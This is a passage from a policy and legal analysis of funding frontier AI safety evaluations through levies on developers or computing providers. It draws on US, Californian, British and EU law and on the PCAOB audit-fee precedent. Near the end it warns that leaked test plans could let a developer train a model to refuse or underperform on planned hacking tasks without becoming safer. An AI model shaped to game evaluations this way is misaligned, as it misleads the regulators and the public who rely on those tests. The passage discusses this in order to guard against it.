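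A charge on computing would reach the hosts but barely change their prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured ability. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models still handled about 80 per cent of use on OpenRouter, though they cost six times as much on average. A 0.04 per cent charge would make almost no difference to gaps this large, even if hosts passed on all of it.

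A fee per model would be more harmful. The illustrative fee of $4.2 million might deter a university or a small company from publishing a model it had planned to give away. Charging the hosts for testing, as Thomas proposes for foreign open-weight models, would give each host a reason to wait for another to pay first. Some open models have more than 20 hosts, and whichever one paid $3 million for the first test would be helping its competitors. If 20 hosts shared the cost, they would pay $150,000 each, and a pooled fund is a simple way to make them share it.

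Thomas would also make whoever submits a failed model pay for retesting it, and require hosts to attest that they have not altered an approved model to weaken its safeguards. The attestation matters for the budget because a host can change an open model after the fund has paid to test it. If every substantial alteration needed a new evaluation, open models could account for a far larger share of the fund's costs than of the market.

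### Foreign developers and the location of computing

If a country charged only its own developers, their foreign rivals would have a small cost advantage. A levy on sales to customers in that country would treat both alike, wherever they trained their models, but it would be harder to collect from a company with no local office. Thomas proposes a law forbidding cloud companies, resellers and businesses from offering a foreign closed model unless the regulator has certified it. These companies could also withhold the levy from their payments to the developer. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get around the rules, but he thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

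Several countries might also charge for testing the same model. If ten countries each set up a $100 million fund, the $1 billion total would be about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. Thomas favours Google's long-term solution, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals.

A charge on computing gives companies only a very weak reason to move data centres abroad. Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt all year and sells $10 billion of computing. A 0.04 per cent charge would cost it $4 million, whereas paying one cent more per kilowatt-hour for electricity would cost it about $88 million. Moving the invoices to a foreign subsidiary would be much cheaper than moving the computers, so the law should base the charge on where the computers are.

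### Too heavy for entrants or too light to matter

A levy split equally among developers would entrench the leading ones, but a levy set at a small percentage of revenue mostly would not. Entry at the frontier was already difficult without a levy. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, but most of the newcomers specialised in open models, and the number making closed models stayed fairly stable. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. A $1 million minimum fee would not deter a company that can raise enough to compete with spending on that scale.

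The lead among existing companies changes quickly, though. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. A badly designed fee could drive out a smaller company that might have produced the next leading model. It could also raise the remaining companies' profits, as in the five-firm example, so legislators should be suspicious if large developers ask for equal contributions.

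The levy would have little effect on prices. It would also do little to discourage dangerous models, because a developer would pay nearly the same whether its models were safe or not. But the money would matter a great deal to evaluators. The AI Safety Fund started with little more than $10 million, about a tenth of the illustrative yearly budget.

The levy might also grow. With a budget ten times larger, an established developer would pay about 1 per cent of its revenue. If its profit margin were 5 per cent and it could pass none of the levy on, it would lose a fifth of its profit. If six firms split the larger budget equally, the start-up would owe $167 million, more than three times its revenue.

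### The cost of waiting for a test

If testing holds up a release, the delay can cost a developer far more than the levy. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to the sales of a developer that already earns $50 billion. Releasing it 30 days late would postpone about $820 million of sales, while a 0.1 per cent levy would cost $50 million for the whole year. The developer would still make some of the postponed sales later, but would probably lose others to rivals, since Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model typically keeps its position for only a few months.

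A start-up may suffer more from the same delay. An established developer can keep selling its previous model, but a start-up with nothing else to sell and costs of $20 million a month would use up that much of its investors' money during a one-month wait, which is more than its share of the fund under an equal split. Making every developer wait for a test could therefore favour incumbents even if the levy did not.

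Requiring models to pass a test before release would cause this delay no matter who paid the evaluator. Delay starts only when the developer would otherwise have released the model, so Hassabis's proposal that developers submit models up to 30 days before release would add little delay if they spent those days on their own final checks. If the test finds a serious danger, holding back the model is the benefit the levy was meant to provide.

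More money can sometimes shorten the wait. If a second team of evaluators cost $3 million and saved ten days, the developer in the example would bring forward about $270 million of sales. It would gain from paying a higher levy if the fund could find enough qualified people. A legal deadline for evaluators would also limit the delay, but the time allowed should start only when they have the access they need. Otherwise a developer could use up that time by handing over its model late.

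## Choosing the legal form: fee or tax

A levy can be a fee or a tax. A fee pays for something the payer receives or covers the cost of regulating the payer. A tax is a compulsory payment for public purposes, and the payer may get nothing in return.

Fees and taxes are subject to different legal rules. In California a bare majority of legislators can pass a fee, but a tax needs two-thirds. In the European Union a single member government can block a tax. A fee normally can't exceed the cost of the activity it pays for, while a tax can raise any amount for any purpose the legislature chooses. Courts classify a charge by looking at who pays, how much and for what, even if the law calls it a "contribution" or "assessment".

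### Two Supreme Court cases on charging an industry

A 1952 statute lets any federal agency set fair fees for its services, taking account of its costs, the value to the recipient and public policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used it to charge cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber, which it calculated would recover the whole cost of regulating them. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court thought that this came too close to taxation. It wrote that a fee is "incident to a voluntary act", such as asking for permission to practise law or build a house. It therefore read the statute as allowing only charges based on the value to the recipient.

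In *FPC v. New England Power*, a companion case about annual charges on power companies, the Supreme Court held that a fee under the 1952 statute requires an application or a specific service that benefits the payer. A federal agency might be able to use that statute to bill a developer that asked for a test, but it could not use it to bill all frontier developers for a shared fund.

Congress can pass a new statute that goes further, as it did in 1985 when it told the Secretary of Transportation to recover the full cost of two pipeline safety programmes from the companies they regulated. According to a Justice Department brief, the first fees were $23.99 per mile of gas pipeline and $6.41 per mile of pipeline carrying hazardous liquids. Mid-America Pipeline sued after it got a bill for $53,023.52, which works out to 8,272 miles at the hazardous liquids rate.

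The company argued that the fee was really a tax, and that Congress must give an agency stricter instructions when it hands over part of its taxing power. At oral argument, one justice pointed out that people who pay to camp in a national park get something in return, whereas pipeline companies hadn't asked for safety controls. But in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charge and saw no need to decide whether it was a fee or a tax. The Secretary could collect only from companies that the two safety laws covered, and could spend the money only on administering those laws. The Court found these limits sufficient, and Congress had stated explicitly that it intended to recover the full cost.

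*Skinner* is probably the best federal precedent for a levy on frontier developers, because it also concerned an industry paying for safety checks it had not requested. The pipeline law allows a charge on revenue. Its current version, *49 USC 60301*, requires fees to be reasonably related to miles of pipeline, volume carried over distance, revenues or a combination of them.

### The San Juan Cellular factors

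After *Skinner*, the label does not matter for one constitutional question, but it still matters under other laws. The First Circuit's *San Juan Cellular Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission of Puerto Rico* (1992) is a useful guide to how American courts distinguish a fee from a tax. Puerto Rico's regulator had charged a private telephone company 3 per cent of its gross revenue, while a government-owned competitor paid nothing. The company sued in federal court. The regulator had called its charge a fee, but it now argued that the charge was a tax, because a federal statute bars federal courts from blocking Puerto Rican taxes if the local courts offer an adequate remedy. A similar statute protects the states' taxes.

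Chief Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, described a spectrum from the classic tax to the classic regulatory fee. A legislature imposes the classic tax on many or all citizens and spends the money from a general fund for everyone's benefit. An agency imposes the classic regulatory fee on the firms it regulates and keeps the money in a special fund to help cover its costs. For charges in between, courts look mainly at how the government uses the money. An earlier court had called a Wisconsin charge on lorries a tax because it helped build roads, and had indicated that another was a fee because it paid for identifying authorised vehicles.

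Puerto Rico's charge closely resembled a fee. An agency imposed it, the money went into a special fund, and the fund paid for the agency's investigations, experts and equipment. The First Circuit rejected the idea that a charge becomes a tax whenever a company pays more than the cost of regulating that company alone, and it read *National Cable* as a decision about one statute.

The judges also did not object to a possible surplus. Money left over after five years would go to Puerto Rico's general fund, but nothing suggested that the amount would be large. They contrasted the case with a Connecticut lorry registration fee that raised $10 million to cover regulatory costs of $90,000, which a court had called a tax. A testing fund that spent a quarter less than planned in its first year would have a far smaller surplus relative to its costs.

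### How much Congress has to decide

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a challenge to a much larger pooled fund. Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises connections for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Each quarter the FCC sets a rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. A testing levy that starts with a budget uses the same calculation. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 per cent. Congress had set no maximum, and the challengers said this gave away its power to tax.

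The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The majority noted that the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators fund themselves through charges for which Congress has set no figure. It called the distinction between taxes and fees "a morass" and was glad not to have to apply it.

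Capping a levy at a "sufficient" amount limits the agency only if the statute specifies what the money must be sufficient for. The telephone law names the beneficiaries and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. A law that let an agency collect enough "to make AI safe" would barely limit the amount. A better law would specify which models the fund must evaluate, which dangers it must test for, and how many repeat tests it may pay for.

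The three dissenters wanted Congress to set a tax rate or at least a cap. A drafter can easily satisfy them by adding a cap, such as the illustrative ceiling of 0.15 per cent of revenue, in case a future Court adopts their view. Thomas's upper limit on his computing charge would serve the same purpose.

### The emergency tariffs decision

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes it riskier to charge AI companies without a new statute. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. They pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but, as the government conceded, may not tax it. Only three of the six relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to speak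 clearly when it delegates a very large power. The distinction between regulating and taxing therefore doesn't depend on the size of the tariffs.

The decision does not affect *Skinner*, because Congress had expressly authorised the pipeline fees. But an agency with power to license evaluators or inspect developers should not assume it can also charge developers for a shared fund.

A lower court soon applied the ruling to a payment the government did not call a tax. In September 2025 the president had imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Twenty states sued, and on 8 June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts found that the payment was a tax the president had no authority to impose, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The judge wrote that it was a tax "regardless of what the payment is called", The American Bazaar reported.

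The litigation isn't over. Bloomberg Government's *Congress' Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee* noted that the US Chamber of Commerce had been denied an injunction against the same payment, but before the tariffs decision, and that its case was on appeal. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reported that an appeals court refused in July to pause the Massachusetts ruling. If that ruling stands, an executive order creating an AI regulator could not also impose a compulsory levy to fund it unless an existing statute clearly allowed the charge.

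### California's two-thirds rule

Several frontier developers are based in California, whose constitution makes the distinction between a fee and a tax far more important than federal law does. Since Proposition 13 passed in 1978, the legislature has needed a two-thirds vote in each house to raise state taxes, which means 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators.

For years the legislature could avoid the rule by charging regulatory fees. In *Sinclair Paint* (1997) the state's Supreme Court upheld a fee on companies whose products had contributed to lead contamination, although the money paid for services to children exposed to lead. Business groups then backed Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010. It defines every compulsory state charge as a tax unless it fits one of five exceptions:

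- a benefit or privilege that the state gives directly to the payer and not to those it doesn't charge
- a service or product that the state provides on the same terms
- the state's reasonable regulatory costs for licences, investigations, inspections, audits and related enforcement
- the use or purchase of state property
- fines and penalties for breaking the law

The exception for regulatory costs looks made for AI audits. The cost-based fees in early drafts of SB 1047 would have fitted it well.

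But the state has to prove that its charge is not a tax. It must show that it collects no more than it needs, and that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden the payer creates or the benefit it receives. A levy on revenue would have trouble meeting the second requirement. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $60 billion in revenue and two releases a year owed $60 million for about $8 million of the fund's work. The state could answer that models with more users need more scrutiny, but that is hard to argue if every evaluation costs the same. A charge passed by a simple majority would be much safer as a fee per model.

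### Britain

British ministers need Parliament's authority to charge anyone. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids raising money for the Crown without it, and judges have applied this rule strictly. After the First World War, the government's Food Controller charged a dairy company twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk. The House of Lords held in *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922) that the charge was unlawful, even though the company had agreed to pay. In 1991 the Lords ruled against a London council that had charged property developers £25 for a meeting about planning applications. A statute that told the AI Security Institute to test models without authorising fees would therefore be a poor basis for billing the companies that made them.

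In *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury normally expects a fee to recover the full cost of a service and no more. A department that wants to charge above cost, or to make some payers subsidise others, generally needs explicit power from Parliament. A levy on revenue would make large developers subsidise small ones, so the statute should explicitly authorise this.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) decides separately whether a charge counts as a tax in the public accounts, whatever the statute calls it. Under international accounting rules, a payment for a licence or an inspection is a fee if the government does some real checking in return and the price is not out of all proportion to the cost. A compulsory payment with no such return is a tax. The ONS counts the Renewables Obligation, which makes electricity suppliers support renewable power, as a tax with matching public spending,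 even though most of the money never passes through the government.

Classifying a testing levy as a tax for statistical purposes would not make it unlawful. It would add the fund's income to the national tax total and its payments to public spending, which would give the Treasury more reason to interfere with both.

### The European Union

The EU passes most of its market rules, including its AI Act, under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, normally at least 15 of the 27, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. But Article 114 excludes "fiscal provisions", and tax measures generally need every government to agree.

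The rule has already affected technology companies. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3 per cent tax on the digital revenues of large companies, which failed the following year because a few governments, including Ireland's, objected. The supervisory fee on very large platforms needed only a majority, and it passed. That fee covers only the Commission's costs, so it is a good model for a charge to fund AI evaluations that the Commission orders. The AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, but it did not create an annual charge on developers to pay for those evaluations.

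A fund with wider aims would be harder to justify under Article 114. In 2014, the EU created a common fund for winding up failing banks and used Article 114 for the basic rules. Governments put the transfer and pooling of the banks' contributions into a separate treaty, partly because Germany doubted that Article 114 allowed this. An AI fund that paid for research grants or tests of everyday products could raise the same doubts.

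### Three designs compared

In the first design, each developer pays for the evaluation of its own model, and a public administrator chooses the evaluator. In the second, all frontier developers pay a share of their revenue into one fund. In the third, companies that sell computing power pay into the fund, which is used to evaluate other companies' models. The answers in the table are judgements about how the rules would probably apply, since no court has considered any of the three designs.

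| Test | Payer's own model | Shared fund, developers pay | Shared fund, computing providers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a US agency use the 1952 fee statute? | Perhaps, if the developer applied for the test | No | No |
| Could Congress authorise it? | Yes | Yes, with clear limits | Yes, with clear limits |
| Could California pass it by simple majority? | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Would British statisticians call it a fee? | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |
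| Could the EU pass it by qualified majority? | Probably | Probably, if it pays only for supervision | Doubtful |

#### Paying for one's own test

If an evaluation costs $3 million and the developer pays $3 million, the charge equals the cost of the work. It looks most like a fee when the developer needs the test to get permission to release the model. The First Circuit cited a ruling that charges by America's nuclear regulator were fees when they covered reviews connected with licensing. If the government decided to test a model already on sale, the developer would get no permission in return, and the payment would look more like a charge for enforcement. California's exception for inspections and audits would still cover it.

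But this design would lose some of the benefits of a fund. Small developers would again pay the full cost of their evaluations, and the administrator would need other income for repeat tests unless it added their cost to everyone's fee.

#### Paying for the group

Once developers share the cost, what each one pays no longer matches what it receives, which rules out the 1952 statute. Under the *San Juan Cellular* approach, the charge still has the main features of a regulatory fee, because the regulated firms pay it and the money funds their regulation. A developer would find it hard to object that some of its money went towards testing a rival.

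Whether the levy is a fee or a tax could depend on what the fund buys. The grants, public reports and tests of everyday products that Kalkar and colleagues want may be worth funding, but much of the benefit would go to people who don't pay the levy. If frontier developers paid for research that any university could use, a California court would have good reason to treat the levy as a tax.

#### Paying for somebody else's test

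A computing provider that develops no models receives neither testing nor permission to release a model. It may not know which models its customers run. Charging it might still be good policy, but the charge legally resembles a tax on one industry to pay for overseeing another. California's voters seem to have had such charges in mind when they passed Proposition 26.

A legislature could strengthen its case by regulating the providers as well. Thomas's ban on uncertified foreign models would do this, because his regulator would spend part of its time supervising the companies that fund it. The providers would then resemble the firms in *San Juan Cellular* in some ways, but this would justify only the part of the charge that paid for supervising them. The problem hardly arises for a federal charge. Telephone companies already pay to connect schools and libraries, and the Supreme Court upheld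 that arrangement without deciding whether the payments were taxes.

A state that can't get a two-thirds majority could recover the cost of each developer's own evaluations through a fee, which needs only a simple majority, and pay for grants and everyday products from general taxation. If it later added a levy for these, it should put the levy in a separate statute, so that losing a lawsuit over it would not stop the testing.

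### Keeping government power in public hands

Whether the charge is a fee or a tax, American law also restricts how far private organisations can exercise powers that belong to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* calls this rule the private nondelegation doctrine. In the first of two leading cases, in 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, because those producers' interests were often opposed to those of the companies they would govern. In the second, in 1940, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

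The telephone fund passed this test in 2025. A private nonprofit owned by an association of telephone companies runs the fund, but the Supreme Court found that the FCC was in control. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and reviews its forecasts before setting the rate. The nonprofit may not make policy, and anyone who objects to its decisions can ask the FCC to review them afresh. The challengers complained that the FCC rarely changed the forecasts, but the majority thought it enough that the forecasts had no effect without the FCC's approval. The Court also rejected a lower court's argument, drawn from an earlier constitutional challenge to the American audit regulator, that two lawful delegations could be unlawful in combination.

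A private administrator for a testing fund could therefore prepare the budget, send the bills and pay evaluators, as long as a government agency set the rate and heard appeals. In the United States, the "publicly accountable" body that Kalkar and colleagues propose should be a government agency, because a nonprofit with a public mission is still private.

Similarly, it would be safer for private evaluators to report their findings and for an agency to decide whether a model can be released. If the law required a pass from a private evaluator before release, the evaluator would in effect decide what the developer could sell.

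Thomas's self-regulatory organisation would be more likely to exceed this limit than a fund, because it would write binding rules as well as spend money. He accepts that its rules could take effect only with the supervisor's approval, and notes that some courts also seem to require that the supervisor be able to edit them. He would also let the supervisor enforce the rules directly against developers, because leaving enforcement entirely to a private body would raise the same constitutional problem.

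Britain has no equivalent constitutional bar, and Parliament can give a private body any powers it spells out. The EU's rule is closer to the American one and came from a dispute over a pooled industry fund. In the 1950s, steelmakers in the European Coal and Steel Community paid into a fund, run by private bodies in Brussels, that evened out the price of scrap metal. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the Community's executive could delegate clearly defined tasks under close supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. An outside administrator could run an EU testing fund under the same conditions, provided the Commission controlled the method for calculating what each developer owed.

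## Collecting a compulsory charge: the American and British audit regulators

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and a compulsory charge to pay for it. The board still bills thousands of companies every year, so the charge is one of the best-tested American examples of making an industry pay for oversight. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does similar work, but companies can refuse to pay part of what it asks for.

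### From a budget to a bill

Section 109 of the Act, now in the U.S. Code, calls the charge the "accounting support fee". Each company's share is calculated from the board's costs.

1. The board draws up a budget for the coming year.
2. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, decides whether to approve the budget and the fee. The fee can't exceed the costs it is meant to recover.
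3. The board subtracts the annual fees that audit firms pay it and any surplus from the previous year, then splits the rest between listed companies and broker-dealers.
4. It divides the listed companies' part among them according to their market value.

The second step takes most of a year. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board sent an outline of its 2026 plans in March 2025. The SEC replied with guidance, reviewed a preliminary budget and sent its formal response in November. The board adopted the final budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January, three weeks into the year it covered.

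The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, and the fee was $306.0 million. Listed companies owed $280.3 million of the fee and broker-dealers owed $25.7 million, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval when *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) was published.

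A listed company's bill comes from a single formula.

**Company's fee = listed companies' total × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies)**

Under the rules in the PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, a company's market value is its monthly average over the previous calendar year. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the board counts a tenth of their value.

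If the combined value were $70 trillion, a company worth $10 billion would owe $280.3 million × ($10 billion ÷ $70 trillion), or $40,043, which the board would round to $40,000. The table applies the same formula to other invented payers.

| Payer | Market value | Value the board counts | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $80 million | $80 million | $300 |
| Large company | $10 billion | $10 billion | $40,000 |
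| Investment fund | $10 billion | $1 billion | $4,000 |
| Giant company | $3.5 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $14 million |

The budget fixes the total charge, so if every company doubled in value, nobody's bill would change. In the board's early bills, just under two-thirds of the roughly 8,500 companies on its list owed $1,000 or less, and the 1,000 largest equity issuers owed 87 per cent of the money, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

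An AI levy would depend much more on individual payers, so a successful appeal could do more damage. Even the giant company in the table pays only 5 per cent of the listed companies' total, whereas a developer with $60 billion of the industry's $100 billion in revenue would pay 60 per cent of a revenue levy. The PCAOB gives companies 60 days to ask for a correction, and it absorbs any loss because correcting one bill leaves the others unchanged. It can easily do without $40,000, but a $100 million testing fund that lost an appeal over a $60 million bill would have to stop work or draw on its reserve.

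Market value is also a better basis for charging listed companies than for charging AI developers. The board takes share prices from commercial data services, and these are harder to dispute than the user counts behind the EU's platform fee. But an unlisted developer has no quoted share price, and Google's market value, like its total revenue, mostly reflects its other businesses.

### Making companies pay

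A company has 30 days to pay before interest accrues at 6 per cent a year. On the $40,000 bill, that is about $200 a month, too little to matter to a company worth $10 billion. After 60 days the board may send a second invoice by certified mail, and after 90 days it may report the company to the SEC. The PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* states that failure to pay is a violation of law.

The more effective threat works through the company's auditor, which may not sign a clean opinion on the company's accounts until it has confirmed that the company has no overdue fee. Listed companies need that opinion for their annual reports, so a small unpaid fee can hold up the whole report. A company with an urgent filing can use a single exception of up to 15 business days, and a pending appeal suspends the ban. The check takes almost no effort. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*,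 the auditor can accept management's word, ask the board's staff or consult a public list of companies that have paid.

An AI fund that copied this rule could help developers avoid scrutiny. A listed company wants its audit opinion, but a developer may be glad to skip an evaluation, and could do so by not paying if evaluators had to stop work over unpaid bills. The threat would work only if the developer needed the evaluation to release its model. Even where the law requires an audit, the penalty for missing it has to be large, and Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is small next to a $60 million levy. A better equivalent might be to stop government agencies from buying a developer's models, or cloud companies from offering them, until the developer pays. The evaluation should still go ahead, with the fund paying for it and recovering the debt later.

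### Adding new payers and a second body

At first only listed companies paid the fee. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the board authority over the auditors of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The SEC (2011) then approved funding rules that extended the fee to broker-dealers. They pay in proportion to their net capital, roughly the financial cushion regulators require them to hold, and those with $5 million or less pay nothing.

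Congress therefore extended the fee when it extended the board's work, and used a different base for the new group. If legislators later wanted an AI fund that began with frontier developers to test everyday products, the businesses selling those products could pay a separate rate as a second class of payers, and frontier developers would not have to subsidise them.

Section 109 also supports the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that writes American accounting rules. FASB previously relied on donations and sales of its publications. It now sets its own budget, which the SEC reviews, and the PCAOB collects the money from listed companies as a separate fee. The arrangement could suit AI, where Kalkar and colleagues want one body to pay evaluators and other bodies to validate the evaluators' methods. Developers could pay for both through one billing office, but no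 body would control another's budget.

Two smaller provisions are also worth copying. Congress let the Treasury advance the PCAOB's first-year costs out of money the SEC had not spent, so the board could hire staff before it had collected any fees. The board's fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so it can't balance its budget by punishing more auditors. An AI fund with power to fine developers should not be able to balance its budget that way either.

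### Companies still hire their auditors

The accounting support fee pays for the inspectors, investigators and rule-writers who oversee auditors, not for the audits themselves. The $10 billion company in the example would pay $40,000 to the board and probably a few million dollars to an audit firm that it chooses and could replace the following year.

Congress tried to reduce this conflict of interest in 2002 without changing who pays. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made audit firms change the partner in charge every five years. In 2011 the PCAOB asked for views on making companies change audit firms periodically, a much smaller step than assigning auditors to them. Many companies and auditors objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such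 a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

The fee is therefore a precedent for collecting money but not for commissioning evaluations. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a levy that pays public inspectors to review evaluators' work, while developers continue to hire the evaluators. Illinois could use such a levy to pay for back-checks under its audit law.

### Whether the inspections work

The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and record cases in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

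The board's own figures are discouraging. In 2023 its chair expected about 40 per cent of the audits inspected the previous year to have at least one serious deficiency. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce called this troubling evidence about a regulator that was then seeking $385 million for the next year (*Twenty Years, Forty %?*, 2023). The rate rose from 29 per cent for 2020 to 46 per cent for 2023, then fell to 39 per cent for 2024. Inspectors also found lower deficiency rates in the 103 broker-dealer audits they reviewed in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

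These rates can't show whether inspections improve audits. Inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky, and the rate can rise because inspectors have become stricter or have turned to harder subjects. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong.

Academic comparisons are more informative, and they mostly favour inspections. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The board could inspect only some of these auditors because some foreign governments had refused to let American inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.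 The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment in Gujarat.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors had found more faults in a firm's checks of financial controls, the firm became more likely to report weak controls at clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

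Inspection therefore seems to make auditors more careful even when their clients pay them, which supports back-checks in AI even without a pooled fund. But accounting inspectors work from detailed standards and years of paperwork, and AI inspectors would mostly lack both.

### The stolen inspection plans

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, cheated on its PCAOB inspections. Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015, and another board employee, Cynthia Holder, began leaking information to him before joining KPMG too. A third employee, Jeffrey Wada, then passed Holder lists of upcoming inspections, according to SEC allegations reported in International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million*. Senior people at the firm used the leaks to improve their paperwork on the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

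The scheme came to light in 2017. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, and courts convicted six people of federal fraud charges. By March 2024, none of the convictions remained in force. According to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024), prosecutors concluded from recent court rulings that an inspection plan has only regulatory value and is not property under the wire fraud law. The board has since tightened its data security and opened an internal tip line.

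Leaked tests would be at least as damaging in AI. A developer that knew which hacking tasks an evaluator planned to use could train its model to refuse them or perform badly on them, without making it safer. A law creating a fund should make it a specific offence to disclose or use confidential test plans, because prosecutors may not be able to rely on general fraud laws.

### Who controls the board

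Congress designed the PCAOB to be hard to interfere with. The SEC appointed the board's five members but could remove one only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing the position or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. After receiving a critical inspection report, a small Nevada audit firm challenged this arrangement together with the Free Enterprise Fund, a campaign group it belonged to.

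In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers by five votes to four. It assumed that a president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and the SEC in turn could dismiss the board's members only for cause. The majority held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over people who exercised government power. It struck out the limits on removing board members and kept the rest of the Act, so the board went on collecting its fee. The SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will, and it removed the chair in 2021.

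The SEC's control over the board's budget matters just as much. The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, objected to the board's salaries in 2007, when he was a commissioner. In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026), he said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". The 2026 budget cut the board chair's pay by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42 per cent. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that the board also expected to shrink from 864 staff to 817 during the year.

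These savings may be sensible, but they show a risk to Thomas's plan, which relies on a private body's freedom to pay AI engineers high salaries. A supervisor that dislikes such salaries can cut them in the next budget without Congress changing the law.

#### The attempt at abolition

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the board. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 for a large budget bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC within a year (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The bill would also have barred the SEC from collecting the fee, which came to $375.9 million that year. The SEC set aside up to $100 million of its own budget request for the extra work, about a quarter of what the board was spending (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025).

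The bill's supporters were using a procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate by a simple majority. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian found that the provision broke the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary matters out of such bills. Keeping the provision would have taken 60 votes, and the Senate dropped it. The board had its own income and so did not have to ask Congress for money every year, but a majority came close to taking that income away and was stopped only by the Byrd rule.

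#### The board in 2026

The board survived with new leadership and a narrower programme. Erica Williams, the chair who had fought abolition, left in July 2025, reportedly at Atkins's request. In June 2026 her eventual successor, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to change the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

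The board has also proposed withdrawing some of its 2024 quality-control rules, including one that would make the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Enforcement often slows when an administration changes, so one year's decline does not prove that the board has become more lenient. Still, secure funding does not guarantee strict regulation, and an AI fund could receive every dollar it was owed yet commission easier tests after a change of government.

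### Britain's partly voluntary levy

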